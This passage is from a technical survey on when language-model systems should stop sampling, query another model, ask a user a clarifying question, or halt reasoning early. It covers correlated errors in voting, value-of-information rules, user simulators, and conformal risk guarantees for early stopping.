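When several models are available, the policy must also choose which one to ask. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, extend Wald's test to this case. They describe each model by its price, its average waiting time and two accuracies, one for each possible truth. They assume that, given the truth and the model chosen, each answer is independent of all earlier ones.

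A model's usefulness depends on how much evidence it supplies per dollar. If a model has the same accuracy a whichever of two answers is correct, each of its answers supplies (2a − 1)·log(a/(1 − a)) of evidence on average. This is 0.83 at 80% accuracy and 1.76 at 90%, so the more accurate model is worth up to 2.1 times the price per answer.

When a model is more accurate on one kind of case than another, it can be more useful for confirming the kind it judges less accurately. Suppose a model checks solutions to mathematics problems, approving 95% of the correct ones and rejecting 60% of the incorrect ones. Its approval is weak evidence because it also approves 40% of incorrect solutions, while its rejection is strong evidence because it rejects only 5% of correct ones. It supplies 0.70 units of evidence per answer when the solution is correct and 1.14 when it is incorrect, so it is more useful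 for confirming that a solution is wrong.

Li and colleagues show that any policy must gather about log(1/α) units of evidence, whichever answer is true. Leaving out waiting time and assuming equal prior chances, the lowest possible cost is roughly

```
log(1/α) · [ ½ · min_j (c_j / I_j,yes)  +  ½ · min_j (c_j / I_j,no) ]
```

where c_j is the price of model j and I_j is its average evidence per answer under each truth. One model minimizes each term. The policy asks the "yes" specialist while the evidence favors yes and the "no" specialist while it favors no. If waiting costs rise in proportion to time, the policy's total cost stays within a constant of the lower bound however strict the error target.

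Li and colleagues also construct cases in which the exactly optimal policy, unlike the nearly optimal one, uses every available model. Close to a boundary, the best model to ask is the one whose next answer would be just strong enough to end the test, and that model can change at every step. However, a single model may not be enough. In their example with two specialists that have opposite strengths, each gathers evidence five times faster when one answer is true than when the other is, and using only one specialist costs three times as much as using both.

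They also compare the test with a plan that fixes the number of queries in advance. If each answer is only slightly better than a guess and the error target is very strict, the fixed plan needs four times as many queries. The ratio is smaller for stronger models, about 2.3 in the 80% example.

Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of 18 models on μ-MATH, a set of 1,084 university-level problems with candidate solutions to judge. At strict targets, the two-model policy cost only a few percent more than an approximate optimum that could use all 18. But they simulated the answers as independent draws from each model's measured accuracies. The experiment therefore tests how to choose models when the independence assumption holds. It cannot show whether a model that has misjudged a solution four times is likely to judge it correctly on the fifth attempt.

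### When the answers share their errors

A model's average accuracy can hide large differences between questions. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on three quarters of questions and 35% of the time on the rest, which again averages 80%. Wald's test with a lead of four almost always gets the first group right. On the second group, it settles on the wrong answer 92% of the time. Overall accuracy is 77%, lower than the 80% from asking once, while the test's calculated confidence is 99.6%.

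*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found a similar effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, by drawing 64 answers to each question from two small models. A majority vote was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger on average than these losses.

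Bahuguna then tried stopping after eight answers if at least 75% of them agreed, and taking all 64 otherwise. For Qwen, this used 37% fewer answers and barely changed accuracy, so agreement predicted the result of the full vote reasonably well. But it was a poor predictor of whether an answer was correct. On the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

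Larger models have this problem too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers, 50 for each case. High self-agreement appeared in 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those were wrong. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a vote over five answers corrected GPT-5 on only 18 of 1,037 law-school admission questions and changed no correct answers to wrong ones. When GPT-5 missed a question, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times. Further answers to those questions gave almost no benefit, even though each one would have raised the confidence calculated with Wald's test.

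Reasoning seems to make errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights for both settings. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem matched more often with reasoning on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancel, so voting corrected about the same fraction of the remaining errors on MATH-500 with or without reasoning. Weighting votes by the model's confidence didn't help in any of 280 tests.

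Errors also overlap across models, so asking several different models does not fully solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard's data and 60% on another's. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

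A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows how quickly correlation uses up the value of extra votes. If N voters are each right with probability p and any two are correlated by ρ, the variance of the share that are right is

```
p(1 − p)/N · (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)
```

With ρ = 0.3, 40 voters are worth about as much as three independent ones, and adding more voters can never raise that number above 3.3.

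### Learning what agreement is worth

Huang and colleagues avoid the difficulty by making a weaker claim. Their confidence level refers to the model's most common answer, which may be wrong, and they leave that case to future work. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes the other count-based rules the same way. On CommonsenseQA, the most common answer was right 87.6% of the time, and the right answer was among the two most common 93.3% of the time.

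Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, address it more directly by estimating reliability separately for each question. They argue that a model's repeated answers to one question are independent, and that errors look correlated because some questions are harder than others. This is exactly true in the example with two groups of questions, where the test failed because it used one accuracy figure for both.

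Their method trains a small neural network on questions with known answers. The network uses a numerical representation of the question and the answers so far to predict the correct label and the answer each model would give next. A Bellman recursion then determines which model to ask, or whether to stop, for any given price of a query. Since the network learns from true labels, it weighs four matching answers by how reliable such agreement was on similar training questions. Disagreement is also useful because it indicates that the question is hard.

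Khalaf and colleagues tested this on seven yes-or-no tasks, including safety classification and judging the actions of AI agents. At nearly all budgets, the method was more accurate than methods that route each question to one model or try models in a set order. On questions where every recorded answer was right, it came within 1.3 points of majority voting with 38–86% fewer calls. On the four tasks where they examined the choice of models, two or three well-chosen models did as well as the full pool, which agrees with Li and colleagues' result. The best model to add to a pool is the one that supplies the most new information beyond what the others provide, which may not be the most accurate one.

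The method needs labeled questions similar to those it will be used on, and the recursion triples in size with each added model. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the error on a single question falls exponentially with spending, but the average error over many questions depends heavily on the hardest ones. If half the questions yield evidence at a rate of 1 per unit of cost and half at 0.1, the overall rate is 0.18, below the average of 0.55. This result assumes that every model does at least as well as a coin toss on every question. If a model is reliably wrong on a question, collecting more of its answers makes the mistake look more certain.

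Discounting correlated votes is a simpler correction, but its benefits may not carry over to new tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes a filter that gives less weight to agreement between models with shared errors. It then uses a small set of trusted labels to choose between the filter and an ordinary vote. This procedure chose the ordinary vote on all eight new factuality datasets.

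## Whether questions to a person need a different rule

A policy can sample a model's answers as often as its budget allows, but a question to a person also takes up that person's attention. On one view, the same rule still applies, so the agent treats a question as another observation and asks when the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On the other view, people differ too much from other sources for the same rule to work. Their attention is limited, they answer late or vaguely, and the model has to choose what to ask as well as whether to ask.

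The evidence suggests that questions to a person can use the same comparison with different inputs. The Bellman recursion can account for late answers, vague answers and scarce attention, but the penalty for asking then depends on the question and on what else the person has to deal with. Choosing a good question is a separate skill, and a better stopping rule can't make up for a model's lack of it.

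### The value of a question

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) formalize the first view for an assistant that can either ask or act. The assistant assigns a probability b(θ) to each thing θ the user might want, and U(θ, a) is the value of action a if the user wants θ. Each possible reply y to a question q would change the probabilities to b_y.

```
V(b)    =  max over a of  Σ_θ b(θ) · U(θ, a)
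VoI(q)  =  Σ_y P(y | q, b) · V(b_y)  −  V(b)
```

The assistant asks the question q with the largest VoI(q) − c, where VoI(q) is the question's value of information and c is the penalty for asking a question. If no question has a value above c, the assistant acts.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a flight without mentioning the time of day. Past bookings suggest a 60% chance the user wants the morning flight and a 40% chance the user wants the evening flight. Booking the right flight is worth 1. If the assistant asks, the reply reveals which flight the user wants 75% of the time and otherwise leaves the probabilities unchanged.

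| Worth of the wrong flight | Book now | Ask, then book | Value of the question | Best choice at c = 0.1 | Best choice at c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Ask | Book |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Ask | Ask |

The second row might describe a ticket that the user can't return. If the assistant asked whenever its confidence was below a threshold, it would do the same thing in both rows, because it is 60% confident in each. Vague replies need no special treatment either, because they lower the value of the question. That value would be 0.40 in the first row if the reply always resolved the uncertainty.

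The rule looks only one question ahead, so it has the same weakness as Russell and Wefald's single-step assumption. It can reject two questions that are useless separately but would settle the matter together.

Dong and colleagues get the numbers from a language model. The model states its probabilities, predicts the user's replies to a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and restates its probabilities after each predicted reply. The table shows the reward for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mix of two guessing tasks. A right answer earns 1 on the animal task and 10 on the medical diagnosis task. The last column gives the best result from simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or stopping at a confidence threshold, with the setting chosen separately for each cost.

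| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The rule needs no tuning and does well when the penalty for each question is small, but at the largest penalty it does worse than never asking. That couldn't happen on average if the model's probabilities were accurate, since the rule allows a question only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The model's estimates of what its questions would achieve were probably too high. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals, and a diagnosis carries ten times the reward.

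### What a question takes from the person

A fixed cost per question is a simplification, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, let the cost vary with the question:

```
attention cost  =  Σ_q [ 1 + (1 − r(q)/20) + (1 − v(q)/10) ]
```

Here r(q) is a score out of 20 for how easy the question is to read, and v(q) is a score out of 10 for how much the agent needs the answer. A language model assigns both. A clear, necessary question with scores of 18 and 9 has a penalty of 1.2 units. A confusing question about something the user has already said, with scores of 10 and 2, has a penalty of 2.3 units.

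To check the measure, two annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of non-tied judgments. Most of this agreement came from how necessary the questions were, while the number of words in them predicted the judgments barely better than chance. When the number of questions differed, the annotators found the conversation with more questions more tiring only 62.5% of the time. They read transcripts of conversations with simulated users and didn't answer any questions, so this is only indirect evidence of how much a question burdens the person who has to answer it.

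The same rule works when the cost varies with the question, because c can become c(q) in the calculation above. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service tasks, and their results show how much depends on the choice of question. In the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points of reward over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. In a shopping task, users held back about seven requirements each, and agents with no limit on questions still learned only 31% of them.

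Limiting agents to one, two or three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively. The agents kept 86–94% of their total reward, but they would have earned much of that without asking anything. They kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the reward that questions added. Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points per unit of attention, roughly half the average for all questions. A limit is therefore better for a user who would give up more than about two points to save a unit of attention.

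Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of the value-of-information rule, which lowered the reward from 49.4 to 47.4 without reducing the attention cost. But this is a weak test of Dong and colleagues' idea. The original rule compares the cost with how much a reply would improve the decision, while Zhang and colleagues' version compares it with how much the reply would reveal about the user's needs, which can be a lot even when the best action stays the same.

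### Searching, asking and working

People also answer late, and an agent can do other things while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that lacks one requirement for its task, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, the agent can search old records for the requirement or do a unit of work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question to a person, who is available in each period with probability a. Until the person answers, the agent can keep searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

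The records contain the requirement with probability p. If they do, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

```
q(k)  =  p·α·(1 − α)^k  /  [ 1 − p + p·(1 − α)^k ]
```

This chance falls with each failure, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the requirement. The agent loses w for each period the task is unfinished, c for each search, κ for sending the question and η for the person's time in answering it.

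Consider an agent that has finished all its other work. Wang and colleagues prove that its best policy depends only on the number of failed searches. It searches until the failures reach one threshold, and then asks. After asking, it searches whenever the person is unavailable, as long as

```
q(k) · (η + w/a)  >  c
```

The term in brackets is what a successful search would save at that point, namely the person's time and an average wait of 1/a periods. The condition stops holding after enough failed searches, which gives a second threshold. The table uses the paper's example, with w = η = 1, a = 0.5, c = 0.1, p = 0.6 and α = 0.5.

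| Cost of sending the question (κ) | Failed searches before asking | Failed searches at which a waiting agent stops searching |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 60 | 6 | 5 |

Either threshold can be higher because sending the question changes the value of a search. Before the agent asks, a successful search lets it avoid κ, but searching also uses up a period in which the person might have answered. After the agent asks, a search can no longer avoid κ, and it delays nothing because the agent searches only while the person is away. When κ is small, the delay matters more, so the agent asks at once. When κ is 60, the agent searches past the point at which an agent waiting for an answer would have stopped.

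It can make sense for an agent to ask sooner when it has other work to do. Suppose a single search shows whether the records contain the requirement, p is 0.5, κ is 1 and the other values are as before. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person answers half the time. An agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately. If the person is available, the answer arrives while the agent does work it had to do anyway, and if the person is unavailable, the agent searches. The person now answers 75% of the time.

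The same example shows that a policy that asks few questions isn't necessarily good. If the agent with work left had to stop searching once it asked, it would do better to search first. The person would then have to answer only half the time, but the expected total cost would rise from 3.55 to 3.60.

Most stopping problems center on whether to act on a guess, but the model's agent can't finish a task on one, and every answer it gets is correct. An agent can therefore use the two thresholds to decide when to ask for something it must have, but not whether its present guess is good enough to act on.

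### Several tasks and one person

A fixed price for a question fails when several agents depend on the same person. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated from each task alone can always tell the person which question to answer first. In their example, the person is always available and answers one question per period:

- Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search would settle it with probability 0.75.
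- Task B has a delay cost of 1, and a search would settle it with probability 0.10.
- Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can settle it.

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 rather than 6.14. With C waiting too, the person should answer B first, for 7.36 rather than 7.65. The order changes, even though A and B are the same as before, because A's agent will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free for C.

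Each question therefore also delays other tasks, which adds to its cost. If two tasks have no other work left and neither search can succeed, the added cost is the smaller delay cost divided by a, the fraction of the time the person is available. If the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the added cost is 2. Wang and colleagues' policy estimates this added cost for every pair of tasks and sums the estimates, because an exact solution takes too much computation for more than a few tasks.

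On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy's average cost was 0.07% above the optimum. The average was 1.24% above for a policy that decided well for each task but ignored the others, and 31% above for one that always asked and never searched. With so few tasks, an agent gains much more from timing each task's questions well than from allowing for the other tasks. Allowing for them matters more as tasks accumulate, and with 48 tasks it cut costs by 12%.

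Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the person. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11% less than the one that ignored other tasks. That figure is an average over only ten sets of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, although the mathematical model predicts a similar saving of 9%. The two policies cost the same when searches were expensive but the person was always available.

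### Choosing the question and deciding to stop

These calculations assume that the agent already has suitable questions. Dong and colleagues supply a list of questions, Wang and colleagues give each task exactly one, and in CaRT's medical experiment a separate model asked them. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how well models choose questions, and measures this separately from the final answer.

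The MT-InfoSeek benchmark has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most problems, the smallest set of missing facts that would determine the answer is known, and k is the number of facts in that set. Suppose a model knows only that an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. The model may need to learn whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers, so k is 3. At each turn, the model asks for one fact or gives its answer.

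Huang and colleagues record whether a model's answer is right and whether the facts it has collected determine the answer, which they call final sufficiency. The two measures can differ widely. On MediQ, an earlier medical benchmark, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 58–69% of cases right without asking any questions, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model collected the information it needed.

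They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and a range of open models, and the logic problems separate three abilities most clearly:

- **Judging how much is missing.** The models said that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of problems. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it.
- **Choosing the facts.** When they had to name the whole set in advance, no model got more than 40% of the sets exactly right at k = 2, or 20% at k = 3. Telling them the value of k helped only a little.
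- **Stopping.** The models often answered before they had enough facts. The more facts a problem lacked, the more closely a model's success followed the number of turns it took. The correlation across models rose from 0.19 to 0.66.

A poor first question did little harm if the second was good. For 12 of 14 models, these conversations ended with sufficient facts nearly as often as those with a good first question, with a gap of no more than five percentage points. The comparison includes only conversations with a good second question, so it shows that models can recover from a bad start but doesn't measure how often they do.

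The models' main stopping error in these tests was answering too soon, and questions asked after they had enough facts play little part in the conclusions. This is partly due to the test design, since Huang and colleagues don't penalize questions and so count every early answer as a failure. If a correct answer scored 1 and each question deducted 0.2, a model with a 0.9 chance of being right should answer early, even if one more fact would make it certain.

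Even a model that stops asking at the right moment can fail to use what it has learned. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished dialogue from a game of 20 Questions, some identified the target much more reliably than others.

### Training a model on a stated cost

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, train one model to adjust to whatever cost the prompt gives for a question. The model can ask, answer directly, or cover several readings of the user's request in one longer answer. For "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", it could ask whether the user means the men's or the women's team, guess, or give both totals. Its reward is

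```
R  =  accuracy  −  α · (questions asked)  −  β · (words in the answer)
```

Accuracy measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. In training, α is 0, 2 or 20 and β is 0.1, 0.7 or 5. At α = 2, a question is worth asking if it raises expected accuracy by more than two points.

The method uses two copies of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model. One plays a user who knows the intended meaning, and the other plays the assistant. For each request and pair of penalties, the two copies generate many conversations. Training then favors the sequence of actions with the highest average reward over all the possible meanings. Rewards are averaged because a direct answer sometimes earns a high reward by a lucky guess, and a model trained on single conversations would learn to copy it.

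The table shows how often each model asked a question on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions of which some are ambiguous.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompt only | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt only | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemma 2, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |

The trained model asked less often as the penalty for asking rose, including at penalties it hadn't seen in training, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often. On ambiguous questions the trained model's average reward was 6.6, compared with −15.4 and −19.9 for the two Gemini models, although both could answer more of them correctly. Gemini 3 Flash lost much of its reward by giving long answers that covered several meanings. This training goes further than that of Ye and colleagues, whose search agents learned two effort levels, because it uses numerical penalties.

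Overall rates can be right while many individual decisions are wrong. On AmbigQA, when α rose from 0 to 20, the trained model made fewer than half of the changes that would have been best, and about half of the changes it did make were correct. Both figures were about 60% on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents. The model could ask at most one question per conversation, so the experiment doesn't test when to stop asking a longer series of questions. Berant and colleagues leave open how an assistant would learn how much of a burden a question is to a particular user.

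### Simulated and real users

Berant et al. and Zhang et al. simulated users with language models, and Wang et al. used a script. How far their results apply to people depends on how closely these simulated users behave like people.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators interact with the same customer-service agent on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier by volunteering more details at the start, staying polite and rarely objecting when it made a mistake. Only 1% of the messages from a GPT-4o simulator were short, compared with 29% of those from people.

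Simulated users can distort a stopping policy's comparison between asking and answering. A simulator that volunteers its requirements leaves less for a question to discover, so questions look less useful than they are. A simulator that replies fully and never loses patience makes each question look more useful and less burdensome than it would be with a person. The net effect could favor either asking or answering.

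The study's human participants played a role from written instructions, so the study can't show how much a question burdens a customer with a real problem. It also used the same agent throughout, so it didn't compare stopping policies on real users.

Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar retail tasks. Simulations overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Switching the model behind the simulator changed the success rate by up to nine percentage points, more than many of the differences between stopping policies.

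Training simulators on real conversations hasn't clearly solved the problem. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes one simulator trained this way that lowered assistants' apparent performance and exposed weaknesses that more cooperative simulators had hidden. But lower scores don't show that a simulator is realistic, because they can also come from a simulator that plays its role badly. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to behave like users or people. All four produced lower success rates than human users did, which the researchers attributed to the models' trouble following the role rather than to realistic behavior.

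Checks on simulators can fail as well. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave simulators ten faults, such as ending conversations early or stating every requirement at the start. Three existing sets of checks each detected only five or six. Their combined scores even favored simulators instructed to accept broken work. A new set of checks detected all ten. When the researchers then compared six simulators, none was best on every level.

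Findings about asking questions can reverse when the simulated user behaves differently. Zhang and colleagues added a review step in which the agent checks each proposed question against a record of what the user has already said. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the review raised reward by 11.7 points when simulated users revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions. Nobody has established which kind of simulated user behaves more like real customers.

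## Whether the errors from early stopping can be bounded

A model that stops early will sometimes get a question wrong that it would have got right with more reasoning. A developer can't guarantee that this happens on at most 5% of questions just by requiring 95% confidence before stopping.

Ding and colleagues found that a model's confidence can be far from its accuracy on questions about little-known facts. Wang and colleagues show in *Conformal Thinking* that the threshold needed for a given error rate also differs widely between signals. Repeated checks also make a wrong stop more likely. If a signal has a 1% chance of wrongly passing the threshold at each of 20 checkpoints, and these chances are independent, about 18% of traces will stop wrongly.

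The developer therefore has to measure the errors of the whole stopping policy, which takes questions with known answers. The model answers each one with full reasoning, and the developer replays the policy on the recorded traces and counts the questions it loses. The true share of such questions is the lost-correct risk, R. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* shows that it also limits the drop in accuracy:

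```
accuracy(full) − accuracy(policy)  =  R − P(full wrong, policy right)  ≤  R
```

Choosing the threshold that stops earliest while causing errors on under 5% of the sample doesn't guarantee an error rate under 5% on new questions. The sample may happen to produce unusually few errors, and the more thresholds a developer tries, the more likely it is that at least one looks safe by chance.

### Learn-then-Test

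Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, deal with both problems by treating the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For a stopping policy, the procedure is as follows:

1. Before looking at the calibration questions, list the candidate thresholds from the most cautious to the most aggressive.
2. For each candidate, assume that it is unsafe, meaning that its true risk is above the target α.
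3. Count its losses k on n calibration questions, and calculate the chance of seeing so few if its risk were exactly α. This is the p-value.
4. Starting with the most cautious candidate, certify each one whose p-value is at most δ. Stop at the first failure.
5. Use the cheapest certified candidate, or full reasoning if there is none.

```
p-value    =  P[ Binomial(n, α) ≤ k ]
guarantee:    P[ R ≤ α for every certified candidate ]  ≥  1 − δ
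```

The probability in the guarantee refers to the draw of the calibration questions. With δ = 0.05, at most one calibration set in 20 would lead the developer to certify an unsafe threshold.

The list can be long because the candidates are tested in a fixed order. To certify any unsafe candidate, the procedure must first pass the earliest unsafe one on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. The simpler Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With 100 thresholds, 500 questions and a 5% target, it would reduce the number of losses allowed from 16 to 10. However, with a fixed order, one unlucky failure ends the search, even if later thresholds are safe.

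### What 99 or 500 questions can certify

Suppose the target is 5% and the required confidence is 95%, so α and δ are both 0.05. With 99 calibration questions, a policy whose true risk is 5% would lose about five. It would lose at most one with probability 3.9%, and at most two with probability 12.2%. Only the first probability is below δ, so a policy may lose at most one question.

With 500 questions, the p-value is 3.4% for 16 losses and 5.6% for 17, so the limit is 16. The last column below shows how often a policy whose true loss rate is 2% would pass its test.

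| Calibration questions | Losses allowed | Share allowed | Chance of passing at a true risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 99 | 1 | 1.0% | 41% |
| 500 | 16 | 3.2% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% | over 99% |

With fewer than 59 questions, no policy can pass, because even a perfect record is too likely to be luck. The guarantee still holds with a small sample, but safe policies fail, so the developer has to use a more cautious one and gives up some of the savings. Calibration samples can easily be small. On GPQA Diamond, *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* had only 99 questions for calibration after setting half aside for testing.

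### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the average risk instead. For a loss of 0 or 1, their method picks the most aggressive threshold that satisfies

```
(k + 1) / (n + 1)  ≤  α
```

The 1 added to the numerator counts the next question as a loss in advance. At a 5% target, the policy can have up to 4 losses in 99 questions or 24 in 500, many more than Learn-then-Test allows.

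Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one. Suppose the policy makes an error on each question whenever the threshold is below a level specific to it, and these levels vary smoothly. A threshold chosen from 99 questions would then have a true risk above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets, compared with 4% under Learn-then-Test. With 500 questions, the share is still about 47%, although the excess risk is usually smaller. Conformal risk control therefore suits a company that calibrates many policies and cares about their combined errors, while Learn-then-Test is better for a developer who deploys one policy and wants it to be safe.

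Conformal risk control also requires that a more cautious threshold never cause an error that a less cautious one avoids. Early stopping can break this condition. If a model's provisional answer is right at first, then wrong, then right again at the end, an aggressive threshold stops at the first right answer, while a more cautious one may stop at the wrong answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition the risk can exceed the target by almost any amount. They fix this by counting an error at a given threshold if stopping early causes one there or at any more cautious threshold, which reduces the savings from stopping early. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires that the chosen threshold be stable when the data change slightly. Learn-then-Test needs neither condition because it tests each threshold separately.

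### Thought Calibration

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, use Learn-then-Test to set the stopping threshold of a hidden-state classifier. They picture reasoning as a growing tree in which each step either adds an idea or goes back over an old one, and they want to stop when the tree stops growing. Since no program can see the tree directly, they trained three linear classifiers to stand in for it:

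- The first predicts whether an answer given now would be correct.
- The second predicts whether it would match the answer after full reasoning.
- The third predicts whether the current step attempts an answer without adding anything new.

The study split 1,000 hard mathematics and science questions into 500 for training, 450 for calibration and 50 for testing. With three models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, the classifiers cut reasoning tokens by more than half with little effect on accuracy, and by 60% at most. On AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, which weren't part of the calibration data, they saved at most 20%. On MATH-500, the method was no more efficient than a fixed token budget.

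In one of the paper's examples, a classifier estimated the chance that a model's current answer would be its final one. The model first reached the right answer, 63, at step 38 of 48, when the estimate was 0.72. The estimate fell to 0.48 as the model began to check its work, then rose to 0.985 when the model reached 63 again at step 41. Stopping once the estimate passed 0.9 would have allowed the check and saved the last seven steps.

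The correctness classifier was overconfident and exceeded its error limits, which Wu and colleagues attribute to questions the model could never solve. The classifier that predicts a match did better, including on the new benchmarks. But the main test has only 50 questions, so each one changes the error rate by two percentage points, and the test can't show whether a 5% limit holds.

The risk they bound also differs from lost-correct risk. An answer can match the final answer and still be wrong, and their formula measures the classifier's prediction error rather than the share of answers that change. If the classifier predicts a match with probability 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, the formula gives a risk of 0.18, although stopping changes only 10% of the answers.

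*Online Reasoning Calibration* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the classifier keep learning while the model reasons. The team includes everyone who wrote *Thought calibration*. Whenever the model continues, the classifier takes a small training step as though the answer at that point was not ready. This lowers its score for similar states later in the trace, so the model stops only if something has changed. The team calibrated the whole procedure, including these updates, on 1,000 problems.

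At a 10% risk limit, Qwen2.5-32B saved 47.5% of its reasoning with a classifier trained on correctness and 40.7% with one trained on matching answers. On MATH-500, it saved 67.0% with a classifier that updated and 24.8% with one that didn't. The observed error rate there was low, but the guarantee doesn't apply because MATH-500 was outside the calibration data.

### Conformal Thinking and the choice of signal

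Wang and colleagues calibrate two thresholds, each with its own loss: an upper one for answers that look ready and a lower one for questions that look hopeless. Stopping at the upper threshold counts as an error if the answer is wrong, even if full reasoning would also have been wrong. This loss is stricter than lost-correct risk, which never counts questions the model can't answer correctly even with full reasoning.

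Their correction for small samples is simpler than the binomial test and much more conservative. They accept a threshold only if

```
measured risk + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )  ≤  target
```

Most of the tests used 50 calibration questions. At 95% confidence, the added term is then 0.17, so the method can't certify a target below 17% even with no errors. Certifying a 5% target would take 600 questions without an error, compared with 59 for the binomial test. This explains why *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* reports that the method often found no acceptable threshold at strict targets.

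Wang and colleagues tested four models, one of which also reads images, on mathematics and science questions. For Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, they repeated the calibration with 40 random splits of the data. Thresholds chosen with the correction kept the error below the target on new questions, while those chosen without it often did not. The theory doesn't fully cover the method, because the correction applies to one signal at a time and the method also picks the most efficient of several signals. Allowing for a choice among four would raise the added term from 0.17 to 0.21. The correction is probably conservative enough that this omission did no harm in these tests.

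The signals were the probability of the provisional answer, the entropy of its first token, the number of tokens so far and, for Qwen3-8B, a hidden-state classifier. No single signal saved the most at every risk level, so the best one at a 20% error limit may not be the best at 5%. Using the calibration questions to choose a signal for each limit worked better overall. For Qwen3-8B, the classifier was consistently chosen this way, but Wang and colleagues had trained it on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, which overlap with their AIME test set.

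The savings depend on how much accuracy the user gives up. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping* retested Conformal Thinking on 12 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark, using only an upper threshold and the best of three signals. Full reasoning scored 72.6% on average, while Conformal Thinking scored 68.3% using at most 80% of the tokens and 54.5% using at most half.

### Giving up on a schedule

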